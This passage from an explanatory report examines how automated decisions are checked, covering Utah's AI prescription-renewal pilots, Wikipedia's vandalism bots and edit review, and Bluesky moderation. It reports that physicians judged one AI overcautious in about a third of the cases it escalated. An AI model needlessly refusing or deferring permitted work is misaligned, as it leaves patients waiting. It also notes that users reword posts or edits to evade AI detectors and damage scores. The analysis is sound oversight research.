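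Nolla can advance after fewer cases than the others even though its AI takes on more of the doctor's work. This is defensible because an unsuitable acne cream usually does less harm than an unsuitable heart medicine. Nolla's use of two independent physicians provides a second check and also shows how often physicians agree with each other. Without that figure, it is hard to interpret how often they agree with an AI.

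### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, when physicians were still approving every renewal in advance. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of its recommendations. In the remaining 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians judged the AI overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

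These percentages work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated and the physician found this overcautious | 9 |

At these rates, physicians would still see about a third of all requests in the sampling phase. They would handle the 28 escalated requests and check four to seven of the renewals.

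The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Doctronic can reduce its review costs only if the AI passes. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the review, though it doesn't mean the physicians were careless or biased. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The agreement rate rose from 91% to 97% after a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so this review could raise the rate but not lower it. The 97% is therefore the share of the AI's recommendations that at least one of two physicians accepted, which is a lenient standard. If, for illustration, second physicians had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 86% of the recommendations.

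This choice can determine whether a pilot passes. The 97% figure would meet the threshold set for Nolla but the 91% figure would not, and neither would meet Legion's. Yet the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent physicians agree on only about nine renewals in ten, an AI cannot get 98% agreement from a single physician just by being as good as a physician. It would have to recommend renewals only in cases nobody would dispute, or its reviewers would have to defer to it.

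### Why agreement is not safety

When a physician and an AI agree on a yes-or-no question, either both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = share of cases where both are right + share where both are wrong.

An agreement rate of 97% could mean that the AI and the reviewer were both right in 97% of cases, or that both were right in 90% and made the same mistake in 7%. It is impossible to tell which from the reviews, because a shared mistake also counts as agreement.

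Doctronic's physicians could easily repeat the AI's mistakes because they judged each renewal on the information it had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a dispensing record may lack information found in a full health record, such as a recent pregnancy, a bad reaction to a single dose or blood tests that show failing kidneys. A prescription may also still appear active after a specialist has stopped the medicine. If the patient doesn't mention this, the AI will recommend renewal and the physician will probably agree.

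Physicians may also agree with the AI because they have seen its recommendation, as the radiologists in the anchoring experiments did, or because they are tired of approving routine requests. A better test would give some cases to outside physicians who have the patient's full record but do not know what the AI recommended. These should include cases the first physician approved, because any mistakes that physician shared with the AI would be among them.

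The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated disagreements between its physicians and the AI as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. This is mildly reassuring, but physicians had approved every renewal, so it is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Incident reports also depend on someone connecting an illness with a renewal, which a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never do. Linking renewals to later hospital admissions would be a stronger test, much as cancer registries are used to find cancers that screening missed.

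The safety of AI renewals depends on how they compare with what patients would otherwise get, and the state has a fair point here. It argues in its memorandum that ordinary renewals often involve little review, with a covering clinician working through a queue of requests. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of many medicines without asking the prescriber. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the state cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. But it concedes that missing records matter most for long-term illnesses, which are what Doctronic's renewals treat.

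As a compromise, the memorandum has Doctronic encourage patients to share their health record or accept a free video appointment, and ask for a reason if they decline. The state decided against making either compulsory because many people, including about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate, have no primary care provider. It also relied on the drug list, which already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Keeping both options voluntary protects access, but the AI and its reviewers have the least information about patients who decline both.

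### What a clean record proves

Even if reviewers could recognise every error, a few hundred cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose physicians review *n* renewals and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Statisticians commonly rule out a value of *p* if it would give the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error.

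So 250 renewals without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.2%, and 1,000 with up to 0.3%. Nolla's first 100 patients could show only that the rate is below about 3%. The true rate may well be zero, but Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At an error rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 mistakes, even though the company had a perfect record when it moved to the next stage of review.

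If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the limit doubles, so finding no errors in 250 renewals is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.4%.

The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the reviewed ones, which is why the amendment about medicine groups matters. If 2% of renewals were for drugs that prevent blood clots, only about five of the first 250 renewals would be for these drugs, and five cases without errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. With 250 error-free cases from the group itself, the limit would fall to 1.2%, but Doctronic would have to process about 12,500 renewals of all kinds to collect that many.

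Even a group of drugs can be too broad. The agreement's drug list originally put flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, in the same cardiovascular class as statins, which lower cholesterol. If the groups follow these classes, 250 flawless statin renewals would have counted as evidence that the AI could safely renew flecainide. Removing flecainide solved that particular problem.

A change to the software can also make earlier evidence obsolete. After the results on overcaution, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This would help patients who now wait for a physician unnecessarily. But the extra approvals would come from cases the cautious version had declined to decide, so its good record on easier cases would not apply to them. The Office has welcomed overcaution in a new system and said it is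 in no hurry to reduce it.

### What a monthly sample can find

In the last phase, physicians read only a small share of renewals, and the chance of finding a problem depends on how many renewals are wrong. If a batch contains *k* wrong renewals and physicians read a random share *s* of it, the probability that they read at least one wrong renewal is approximately

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If five renewals in a batch are wrong, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. Physicians would have to read about 45% of the batch to raise that chance to 95%. But if 50 renewals are wrong, a 10% sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one.

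Random samples are therefore good at catching common errors, such as a question the AI regularly fails to ask. They can also catch rarer errors that persist. If five renewals went wrong every month, a 10% sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one within three months and a 96% chance within six, by which time the AI would have issued 30 wrong renewals.

Doctronic's monthly sample would also do little for patients who receive a wrong renewal. Suppose a wrong renewal causes harm evenly over a 30-day supply. If physicians reviewed every case weekly, they would read it after three or four days on average, with nearly 90% of the harm still to come. If they reviewed every case monthly, the average delay would be about 15 days, and half the harm would already have happened. If they also read only one renewal in ten, they could directly prevent at most 5% of the total harm. The sample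 is mainly useful for finding faults in the system that the company can fix for later patients.

Choosing cases by risk can catch more serious errors than random sampling, provided someone has correctly identified where those errors are likely. In a hypothetical month with 1,000 renewals, 50 are for blood thinners, five are wrong, and physicians can review 100. If they choose the 100 at random, they have a 41% chance of reading at least one of the wrong renewals. If they instead review all 50 blood thinner renewals and a random 50 of the rest, they will read all five wrong renewals when those are for blood thinners, but they have only a 24% chance of reading any when all five are for other drugs.

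A sensible programme would therefore divide its reviews between random and risk-based selection. Random selection gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate and can reveal unexpected problems, while risk-based selection puts more reviews where a mistake could kill someone. Nolla's schedule already does this, covering a 10% sample plus every side effect and escalation.

For three of Doctronic's drugs, all of which prevent clots, the state's memorandum proposes stricter checks before the patient receives the medicine instead of relying on a later audit. Before every renewal, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and painkillers that interact with the drug, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need to see a physician and have their kidney function checked at about 90 days.

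### Objections from doctors and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the board had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works. Without one, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

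The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the state could change or cancel it at any time.

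This was a reasonable answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it didn't address the board's broader objection, because the pilot is meant to test whether physicians can stop approving every renewal. Once they do, the state can no longer use this defence. The consumer group Public Citizen also warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

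In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose the later phases, in which the AI renews prescriptions without a physician's prior approval, until independent evidence shows that such renewals are safe. The College argued that agreement rates alone cannot show this, and that physicians may trust the AI's recommendations too much. It wanted studies of whether the system misses clinically important problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for some groups of patients.

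Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, was more sympathetic to the pilot. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute summarises her argument that the shortage of rural doctors makes the idea worth serious consideration. But she criticised the lack of performance data and of any plan for independent evaluation, and pointed out that patients who skip a visit miss the preventive care they might have received there.

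The state has acted on several of these criticisms. It set up a joint working group with the medical board, started the independent evaluation and proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms that denied liability for malpractice. The main dispute is unresolved. The doctors want proof of safety before the AI works without prior approval, while the state hopes to get some of its evidence by letting the AI work that way under close review.

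### When to loosen review and when to tighten it

Legion and Nolla must reach fixed agreement rates, but with only 250 cases, chance can decide whether they pass. Legion must exceed 98%, so it can have no more than four disagreements. It would still pass 13% of the time if physicians disagreed with 3% of the AI's decisions in the long run, and it would fail 32% of the time if they disagreed with only 1.5%. Doctronic's agreement names the measures but sets no pass marks, which leaves the decision to the Office's judgement.

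It would be better for the state to decide first what error rate it will accept for each group of medicines, then work out how many cases are needed to show that the AI meets it. Showing that fewer than 1% of renewals are wrong takes about 300 cases with no errors, and showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes about 3,000. If a mistake with a particular drug could be fatal and the company will never have that many cases, it is sensible to have physicians keep approving that drug in advance, however good the AI's record is with other drugs.

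The cases should also include planted errors, such as invented patients who have started a medicine that interacts with the one they want to renew, to show how far a clean record can be trusted.

The Office has already set some triggers for returning pilots like Nolla's to closer review. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. A missed hard stop, such as a prescription for a pregnant patient, should probably have the same effect. The software is supposed to apply hard stops every time, so one failure shows that something is broken.

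Changes in agreement rates should trigger tighter review more slowly, because small samples vary by chance. Suppose physicians sample 20 renewals a month and tighten review whenever agreement drops below 95%, which takes two disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would trigger tighter review by chance in about 12% of months. Pooling several months of results would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would also delay the warning when the AI really has got worse.

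Approval in advance should also resume for the affected medicines when the model is updated, the drug list grows or the set of questions changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. TechTarget reports that Mello warned about scope creep, in which a vendor substantially changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

Returning to full review also requires enough physicians. At the rates in the first five months, physicians would read about a third of a company's requests in the sampling phase, so going back would immediately roughly triple their work. Unless the company keeps spare review capacity or accepts fewer requests, patients will wait longer for their medicine or physicians will read each case less carefully.

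## Wikipedia: checking edits before or after readers see them

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles without an account, and in most language editions the change is public as soon as they save it. Volunteers and bots then look for vandalism and other damage, and undo what they find by restoring an earlier version of the article. Some editions instead hold newcomers' edits until a trusted volunteer accepts them. Researchers can study both arrangements in detail because Wikipedia publishes a record of nearly every edit and revert.

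### The layers an edit passes through

On English Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot NG uses machine learning to detect vandalism and reverts it without human approval. Its operators limit the share of good edits it may wrongly revert, and that limit determines how much vandalism it catches. With a limit of 0.1%, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page. Under an older limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%.

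If 5% of edits were vandalism, the stricter limit would spare about 140 good edits in every 100,000 edits but leave 750 more acts of vandalism for people to find, or about five for each good edit spared. This can still be a sensible trade, because vandalism that the bot misses may stay up only until a volunteer notices it, while a newcomer whose good edit is removed may never return.

Other software scores edits but leaves the decision to people. A system called ORES estimated the probability that an edit was damaging, and a tool called RCFilters put coloured flags beside high-scoring edits in the list of recent changes. Volunteers patrol this list, or a shorter one covering only the pages they follow. An edit doesn't need approval to stay, so one that nobody notices remains in the article.

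Under Flagged Revisions, readers see the latest accepted version of an article, while edits by people without accounts or with new accounts wait in a queue until a reviewer accepts, corrects or reverts them. Edits by trusted users appear at once. The German edition automatically trusts an account after it has made 300 edits and left at least 30 comments explaining them. Whether an edit is held for review therefore depends on its author, not its content. English Wikipedia uses a similar system, called pending changes, on a much smaller scale.

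### What holding an edit gains and costs

A gate moves the delay from bad edits to good ones. Suppose that a reviewer takes *D* hours to reach an edit under either arrangement. Without a gate, readers see each bad edit for *D* hours. With one, they go without each good edit for *D* hours. If *b* is the share of edits that are bad, *h* is the harm a bad edit does per hour, and *g* is the benefit a good edit provides per hour, then

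average gain from the gate per edit = *D* × (*b* × *h* − (1 − *b*) × *g*).

A longer delay increases the gain or loss from holding edits for review, but doesn't determine which it is. If 20% of newcomers' edits are bad, holding them is worthwhile when an hour of visible damage is more than four times as bad as an hour without an improvement. If only 1% of veterans' edits are bad, the damage would have to be more than 99 times as bad, which is a good reason to publish veterans' edits immediately.

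In practice, good edits may wait longer than the calculation assumes. Patrollers can ignore a harmless edit that is already public, but someone has to approve it if it is held for review. The calculation also assumes that people would contribute as much as before, but many Wikipedia editors have argued that they would not.

### Seventeen editions before and after the gate

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, tested that claim on 17 of the 24 editions that had adopted Flagged Revisions, including the German, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian ones. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and checks whether the later data depart from it. For each edition, they counted edits and reverts monthly for 12 months before and 12 months after adoption. Their model was, in simplified form,

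monthly count = the edition's own trend + jump at adoption + change in slope afterwards + noise.

They measured each count in standard deviations of that edition's monthly figures so that the German edition would not outweigh the smaller ones. The table gives the estimated jumps.

| Outcome | People without accounts | First edits from new accounts | Returning account holders | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
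| Reverted edits that readers could have seen | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits reverted | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

The first row shows a large fall in visible damage from people whose edits had to wait. Some fall was inevitable, because readers never see edits that reviewers reject in the queue. But the size of the fall suggests that reviewers seldom accepted bad edits that others later had to revert. The measure leaves out bad edits that a reviewer accepted and nobody ever reverted.

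Holding edits for review did not noticeably improve what people submitted. The share of edits that were reverted hardly changed in either of the groups whose edits had to wait, although some researchers had expected contributors to take more care if they knew a reviewer would check their work. A community that adopts this kind of review can therefore expect it to protect readers, but not to reduce reviewers' work.

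### Whether waiting drives people away

People without accounts did make fewer edits, by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues describe this fall as not significant after correction for multiple tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below their threshold of 0.00625. In an edition where the monthly count typically varied by 20% around its average, the fall would be about an eighth of average monthly edits by people without accounts. Since the share of reverted edits stayed about the same, checking edits before publication apparently deterred good contributors as well as vandals.

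The number of first edits from new accounts did not change at adoption. Tran and colleagues measured whether newcomers came back by counting how many of nearly two million people who first edited within 90 days of adoption started another editing session within 60 days. Before adoption, about two thirds of registered newcomers whose first edit was not published came back, and the gate lowered this share by only one or two percentage points. The model's coefficients imply almost no change for registered newcomers whose first edit was published.

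Whether a newcomer's first edit was published made much more difference. The same coefficients imply that close to nine in ten registered newcomers returned if it was. Some of this gap must reflect differences between the newcomers, since a vandal has less reason to return than someone who has improved an article. But the gap also fits earlier work. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) linked English Wikipedia's loss of newcomers to its restrictive quality control and to the software that editors used to reject contributions. Those newcomers could see their edits at once but still left, so rejection may do more to drive people away than waiting does.

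However, a 2014 paper by Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, listed in Halfaker's curriculum vitae (2020), reports in its title that review before publication reduces newcomers' productivity on English Wikipedia. The paper covered whole draft articles, which take far more work to write than a typical edit and are presumably more discouraging to lose.

The average over 17 editions could hide serious harm in the slow ones. When Tran and colleagues wrote, the German edition had 19,994 reviewers, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. By then, a newcomer may have forgotten about the edit, and Flagged Revisions doesn't notify newcomers of the decision in either edition. Readers also keep seeing mistakes while the corrections wait for review.

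The study had no comparison group of editions that did not hold edits for review. However, the 17 editions it covered started holding edits at different times, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the results. The statistical model could reliably detect a jump of 0.4 standard deviations but could have missed a smaller loss. The evidence gives some support to the claim that holding edits drives away contributors without accounts, but little to the claim that it drives away registered ones. The effect on contributors remains largely untested for editions where edits wait weeks for review.

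Few other editions can now start checking edits before readers see them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, stopped new deployments of the review software in April 2017 because it had technical problems and took too much staff time to configure and maintain.

### Four outages of ClueBot NG

In the first half of 2011, the bot ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as a natural experiment. Damaging edits stayed up almost twice as long before someone reverted them. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata*, a later paper, adds that vandalised articles received twice as many views as a result. At first, a smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted, but editors caught up later. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that people took over the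 bot's work and did it far more slowly.

An automated first check can catch items that people would never have caught, or catch items sooner than people would have. The outages make it possible to tell these effects apart. In this study, ClueBot NG mostly caught damage that people would have caught later. By contrast, Claude Code's auto mode blocked hundreds of dangerous commands that the human testers had approved.

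A simple calculation roughly reproduces the near-doubling in average revert time that Geiger and Halfaker found when the bot was not running. Suppose the bot reverts a share *c* of vandalism almost instantly and people take their usual time over the rest. Without the bot, people have to revert all of it, and the average time to a revert grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). That factor is 1.7 if the bot catches 40% of vandalism and 2.2 if it catches 55%. The delay would probably have grown more if the extra work had overwhelmed the volunteers. The match is only rough, because the bot catches the most blatant vandalism, which people would also revert fastest.

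Speed matters even though Wikipedia can restore the old text exactly, because readers may already have shared a false claim, perhaps on social media, where harmful posts can spread within hours.

The bot probably contributes more over the long run than the outages suggest. Volunteers had to do its work for a few weeks at most, and might not have kept that up for a year. Reverting obvious vandalism also left them less time to look for hoaxes and other subtle damage. Geiger and Halfaker could count only damage that someone eventually found, so their figures would not include a hoax that went unnoticed because volunteers were busy.

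### How a flag changes who gets reverted

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) used ORES flags as another natural experiment, this time to study the people who use them. It covered 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. RCFilters flagged an edit as "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging" if its score passed the threshold for that label. As in the analysis of the dog X-rays, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design. They compared edits scoring up to 0.03 above or below each threshold and attributed any sudden jump in reverts to the flag.

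The researchers wanted to know whether flags made patrolling fairer. Volunteers without time to read every edit tend to be suspicious of people without accounts, and may overlook equally bad edits by people who have them. RCFilters also displays these clues, including whether someone has a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. The table gives the model's average estimates of how often another editor reverted such edits within 48 hours on English Wikipedia.

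| Flag and type of editor | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging", account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging", no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging", account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging", account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging", account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

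Just below the "maybe damaging" threshold, edits by people without accounts were about three times as likely to be reverted as edits by people with accounts. Flagging edits narrowed the gap considerably at both this threshold and the "likely damaging" one. This was entirely because flagged edits by account holders were reverted more often, as flagging also increased reverts for people without accounts.

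Even treating edits with the same score equally would not have been completely fair. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared ORES's predictions with human labels and found that ORES overestimated how often people without accounts made damaging edits. On average, an edit by someone without an account was therefore less likely to be damaging than an account holder's edit with the same score.

Flags had the opposite effect when editors were compared by whether they had a user page. Without a flag, registered editors who had not created a user page, many of them newcomers, were reverted at almost the same rate as those who had. A "maybe damaging" flag raised their revert rate by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for editors with a user page. A community that introduces flags to protect newcomers could therefore revert them more often. At the "very likely damaging" threshold, the flag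 had a slightly larger effect on people without accounts than on account holders, but this result is harder to interpret because bots on some editions automatically revert edits at that level.

More reverts would be welcome if they were correct. To test whether they were, the researchers counted reverts that a third editor later undid. For people without accounts, a "likely damaging" flag reduced the share of reverts that were undone from about 3.1% to 2.8%, and a "very likely damaging" flag reduced it from 3.3% to 2.9%. The flags had no detectable effect for people without user pages. This is mild evidence that flags led to fewer unfair reverts. But the third editor can often see the same flag and may defer to it. The measure may also miss some unfair reverts because nobody restores a newcomer's edit to an obscure article.

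The jumps also show how much a flag affects whether an edit is reverted. Across all editors, about 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold were reverted, compared with 17% just above it. The edits on either side are nearly identical, so volunteers must be missing a lot of damage that isn't flagged, reverting a lot of acceptable edits that are, or both. The study can't show whether reverts rose overall after RCFilters was introduced, because volunteers who spend more time on flagged edits have less for the others.

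### Text that a machine can write in bulk

All these findings come from a time when people had to type damaging edits themselves and most were easy to recognise. A volunteer can revert an insult in seconds but needs much longer to check a fluent paragraph with an invented reference, because that means looking for the source and reading it. Language models increase the number of edits to check and the time each one takes, so the volunteers who covered for ClueBot NG in 2011 might not be able to do the same with machine-written text.

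The other layers also have new weaknesses. Flagged Revisions gives trusted status to accounts that have made enough edits, and a language model can produce 300 plausible small corrections with little effort. TeBlunthuis and colleagues assumed that few people would craft edits to get a lower damage score, and ORES's developers agreed. That assumption was reasonable when crafting such edits took skill and patience, but a user can now have a model reword an edit as often as they like.

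English Wikipedia first responded by speeding up removal. In August 2025, it allowed editors to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which avoids the usual discussion, during which an article could stay up for a week. The community then adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch, and strengthened it on 20 March 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the ban now also covers text in existing articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz.

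The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to help translate articles from languages they know well enough to check the result. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the German edition went further with a comprehensive ban that almost two thirds of voters supported.

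Wikipedia adopted the stricter rule partly because volunteers had too much to review. An editor told 404 Media, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, that reports about language models had been overwhelming them. The ban can save volunteers work by letting them reject a text because a language model wrote it, without disproving each claim, but they first have to establish that one did. Quartz reports that the guideline warns against acting on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. This protects innocent contributors, but a careful reviewer often still has to check the references.

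Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, spot-checked work by people in its programmes, mainly to see whether their citations were real, and described the checks in its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. In the first half of 2025, its staff found more and more text with signs of AI use, such as bold words or bulleted lists in odd places. They did not consider every use of AI a problem.

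Wikipedia has also added automated checks. Its edit filter compares edits with a set of conditions and can log or block those that match. The filter has included conditions for possible AI-written text since 5 December 2025 and for possible AI-sourced citations since 16 September 2026. LLM Paste Check warns people who paste text that still contains metadata from a major chatbot. The warning appears before they publish, so it may stop a newcomer who doesn't know the rule, but anyone can evade it by removing the metadata or retyping the text.

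The paste warning became the default on English Wikipedia on 24 September 2026 and on the other language editions on 8 October. For those two weeks, the other editions gave researchers the comparison group that the study of Flagged Revisions lacked. Researchers could measure the warning's effect by how often people abandon or rewrite an edit after pasting text with chatbot metadata, provided that Wikipedia recorded such pastes in the other editions before the warning arrived there. This would be a better measure than reverts, because volunteers may take months to find an invented reference.

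## Social media: how much harm a late removal still prevents

Social media platforms, like most editions of Wikipedia, publish nearly everything immediately and deal with harmful material afterwards. How much harm a removal still prevents depends on how quickly posts spread and how soon people lose interest in them.

### From upload to appeal

Most platforms keep their moderation records private, but Bluesky, a network with about 40 million users, publishes its decisions as a public stream. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used this stream to study how the company handles posts. A post takes the following path:

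1. The post goes public at once. If it contains an image, Bluesky sends the image to a commercial classifier, which scores it on more than a hundred visual categories.
2. Fixed rules turn the scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces a "self-harm" label. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app then hides the post, covers it with a warning or leaves it visible.
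3. If the software applies no label, the post stays up, and moderators usually see it only if a user reports it. They make most of the judgements about rudeness, intolerance and threats.
4. An author who disagrees with a label can appeal, and Bluesky can cancel the label.

Other large platforms work similarly, but their software often removes a post instead of labelling it. It may block the post during the upload if a file matches one the platform has already banned.

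Approving every post in advance would take thousands of moderators. Singh and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, nearly four million a day. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite an estimate that a moderator handles 600 to 800 claims a day, so Bluesky would need around 5,000 moderators working each day. They would spend nearly all their time approving harmless posts, since Singh and colleagues judged only 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be harmful. The delay would also spoil ordinary conversation, because few people want to read a comment on a football match hours after it ended.

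When software removes a post and a person reviews it only on appeal, a harmful post disappears quickly, but the author of a harmless one has to notice the removal, object and wait. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It does not require a person to approve the original removal. It also leaves room for software to prepare the decision on the complaint, and the software's verdict may then sway the staff.

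Appeals can take a long time. Bluesky cancelled about 207,000 labels on posts, and the median time from posting to cancellation was 21 hours for self-harm labels, 3.4 days for sexual content, and 12 to 15 days for rudeness and intolerance.

Many mistakes probably never reach an appeal. The researchers re-checked 1,000 labelled posts, divided about equally among nine labels. Weighted by how often Bluesky uses each label, their verdicts imply that about 5% of labels were wrong, while Bluesky cancelled fewer than 2%. The 5% is rough because two thirds of it comes from 16 posts labelled "sexual" that the researchers considered safe.

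### The cost of delay

Suppose a post does harm at a rate that halves every *h* hours. If the rate at the start is *r*, the rate after *s* hours is *r* × 2^(−*s*/*h*). Adding up all the harm after a removal at time *t* gives (*r* × *h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*t*/*h*), and the harm over the post's whole life is *r* × *h* / ln 2. Dividing the first by the second,

fraction of harm prevented = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

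| Removed after | Prevented, half-life of half an hour | Prevented, half-life of one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 79% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 97% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 92% |
| 1 day | Practically nothing | 50% |
| 2 days | Practically nothing | 25% |
| 1 week | Practically nothing | 0.8% |

Both half-lives are realistic. Schneider and Rizoiu use Graffius's 2023 half-lives: 24 minutes for Twitter (now X), 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram, 8.8 days for YouTube and almost four months for Pinterest. At these rates, removing a post after two days would prevent almost none of the harm on X but about 85% on YouTube.

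A platform's average can be misleading, however, because half-lives depend on what researchers count and which posts they choose. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) cites a median half-life of about 80 minutes for a tweet's views. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied posts that had attracted fact-checks and found that these took about six hours to receive half of their first 36 hours' reposts. Misleading posts that many people notice may therefore keep spreading much longer than ordinary ones, which leaves more time to act.

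The same arithmetic applies when software removes a harmless post by mistake. Suppose the software removes the post at upload and the platform restores it a day later, in its old place in people's feeds. The author loses half the audience if the half-life is one day and nearly all of it if the half-life is half an hour. In the second case, winning an appeal helps the author little unless they can post again while people are still interested in the subject.

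### Posts that lead to more posts

The half-life formula treats each post separately and assumes that interest in it fades at a steady rate. Schneider and Rizoiu dropped both assumptions and used a self-exciting model, in which every post temporarily raises the rate at which further posts appear.

The main quantity is *n*\*, the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly prompts. It resembles the reproduction number of a disease. If *n*\* is below one, each chain eventually dies out, and the expected total, counting the original post, is

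1 + *n*\* + *n*\*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*\*).

Removing a post stops it from prompting any more. If a share *s* of its direct follow-ups would have come after the removal, *n*\* falls to *n*\* × (1 − *s*). Schneider and Rizoiu assume that the platform removes each harmful follow-up after the same delay, so the saving applies to every generation:

share of harmful posts avoided = 1 − (1 − *n*\*) / (1 − *n*\* × (1 − *s*)).

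They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022, including 479,051 with the hashtag #climatescam. For this hashtag, the typical *n*\* was 0.75 and the typical half-life was 7.5 minutes. In the model, interest falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so about 14% of a post's direct follow-ups are still to come after 24 hours. If interest kept halving at a steady rate, nothing would be left to prevent by then. Removing every harmful post after 24 hours would lower *n*\* from 0.75 to 0.65 and the expected total number of posts from 4 to 2.8, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, where *n*\* was 0.44, the total would fall by 13%.

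The benefit is greatest for the most contagious posts because their chains are longest. If *n*\* were 0.9 and the same 14% of follow-ups were still to come, removal after 24 hours would reduce the expected total from 10 posts to 4.5. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore advise the people who flag posts to focus on those with an *n*\* above 0.8. In an article on the legal site Inforrm, they suggest using earlier discussions to estimate this value when a post appears. They also warn that people change the wording of their posts to avoid AI detection.

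The result depends heavily on removing the follow-ups. If the platform removed only the original #climatescam post after 24 hours, the reduction would be about 10% instead of 29%. Schneider and Rizoiu did not observe any removals. They fitted the model to all posts with each hashtag and assumed that harmful and harmless posts spread in the same way.

### How long illegal posts stay up

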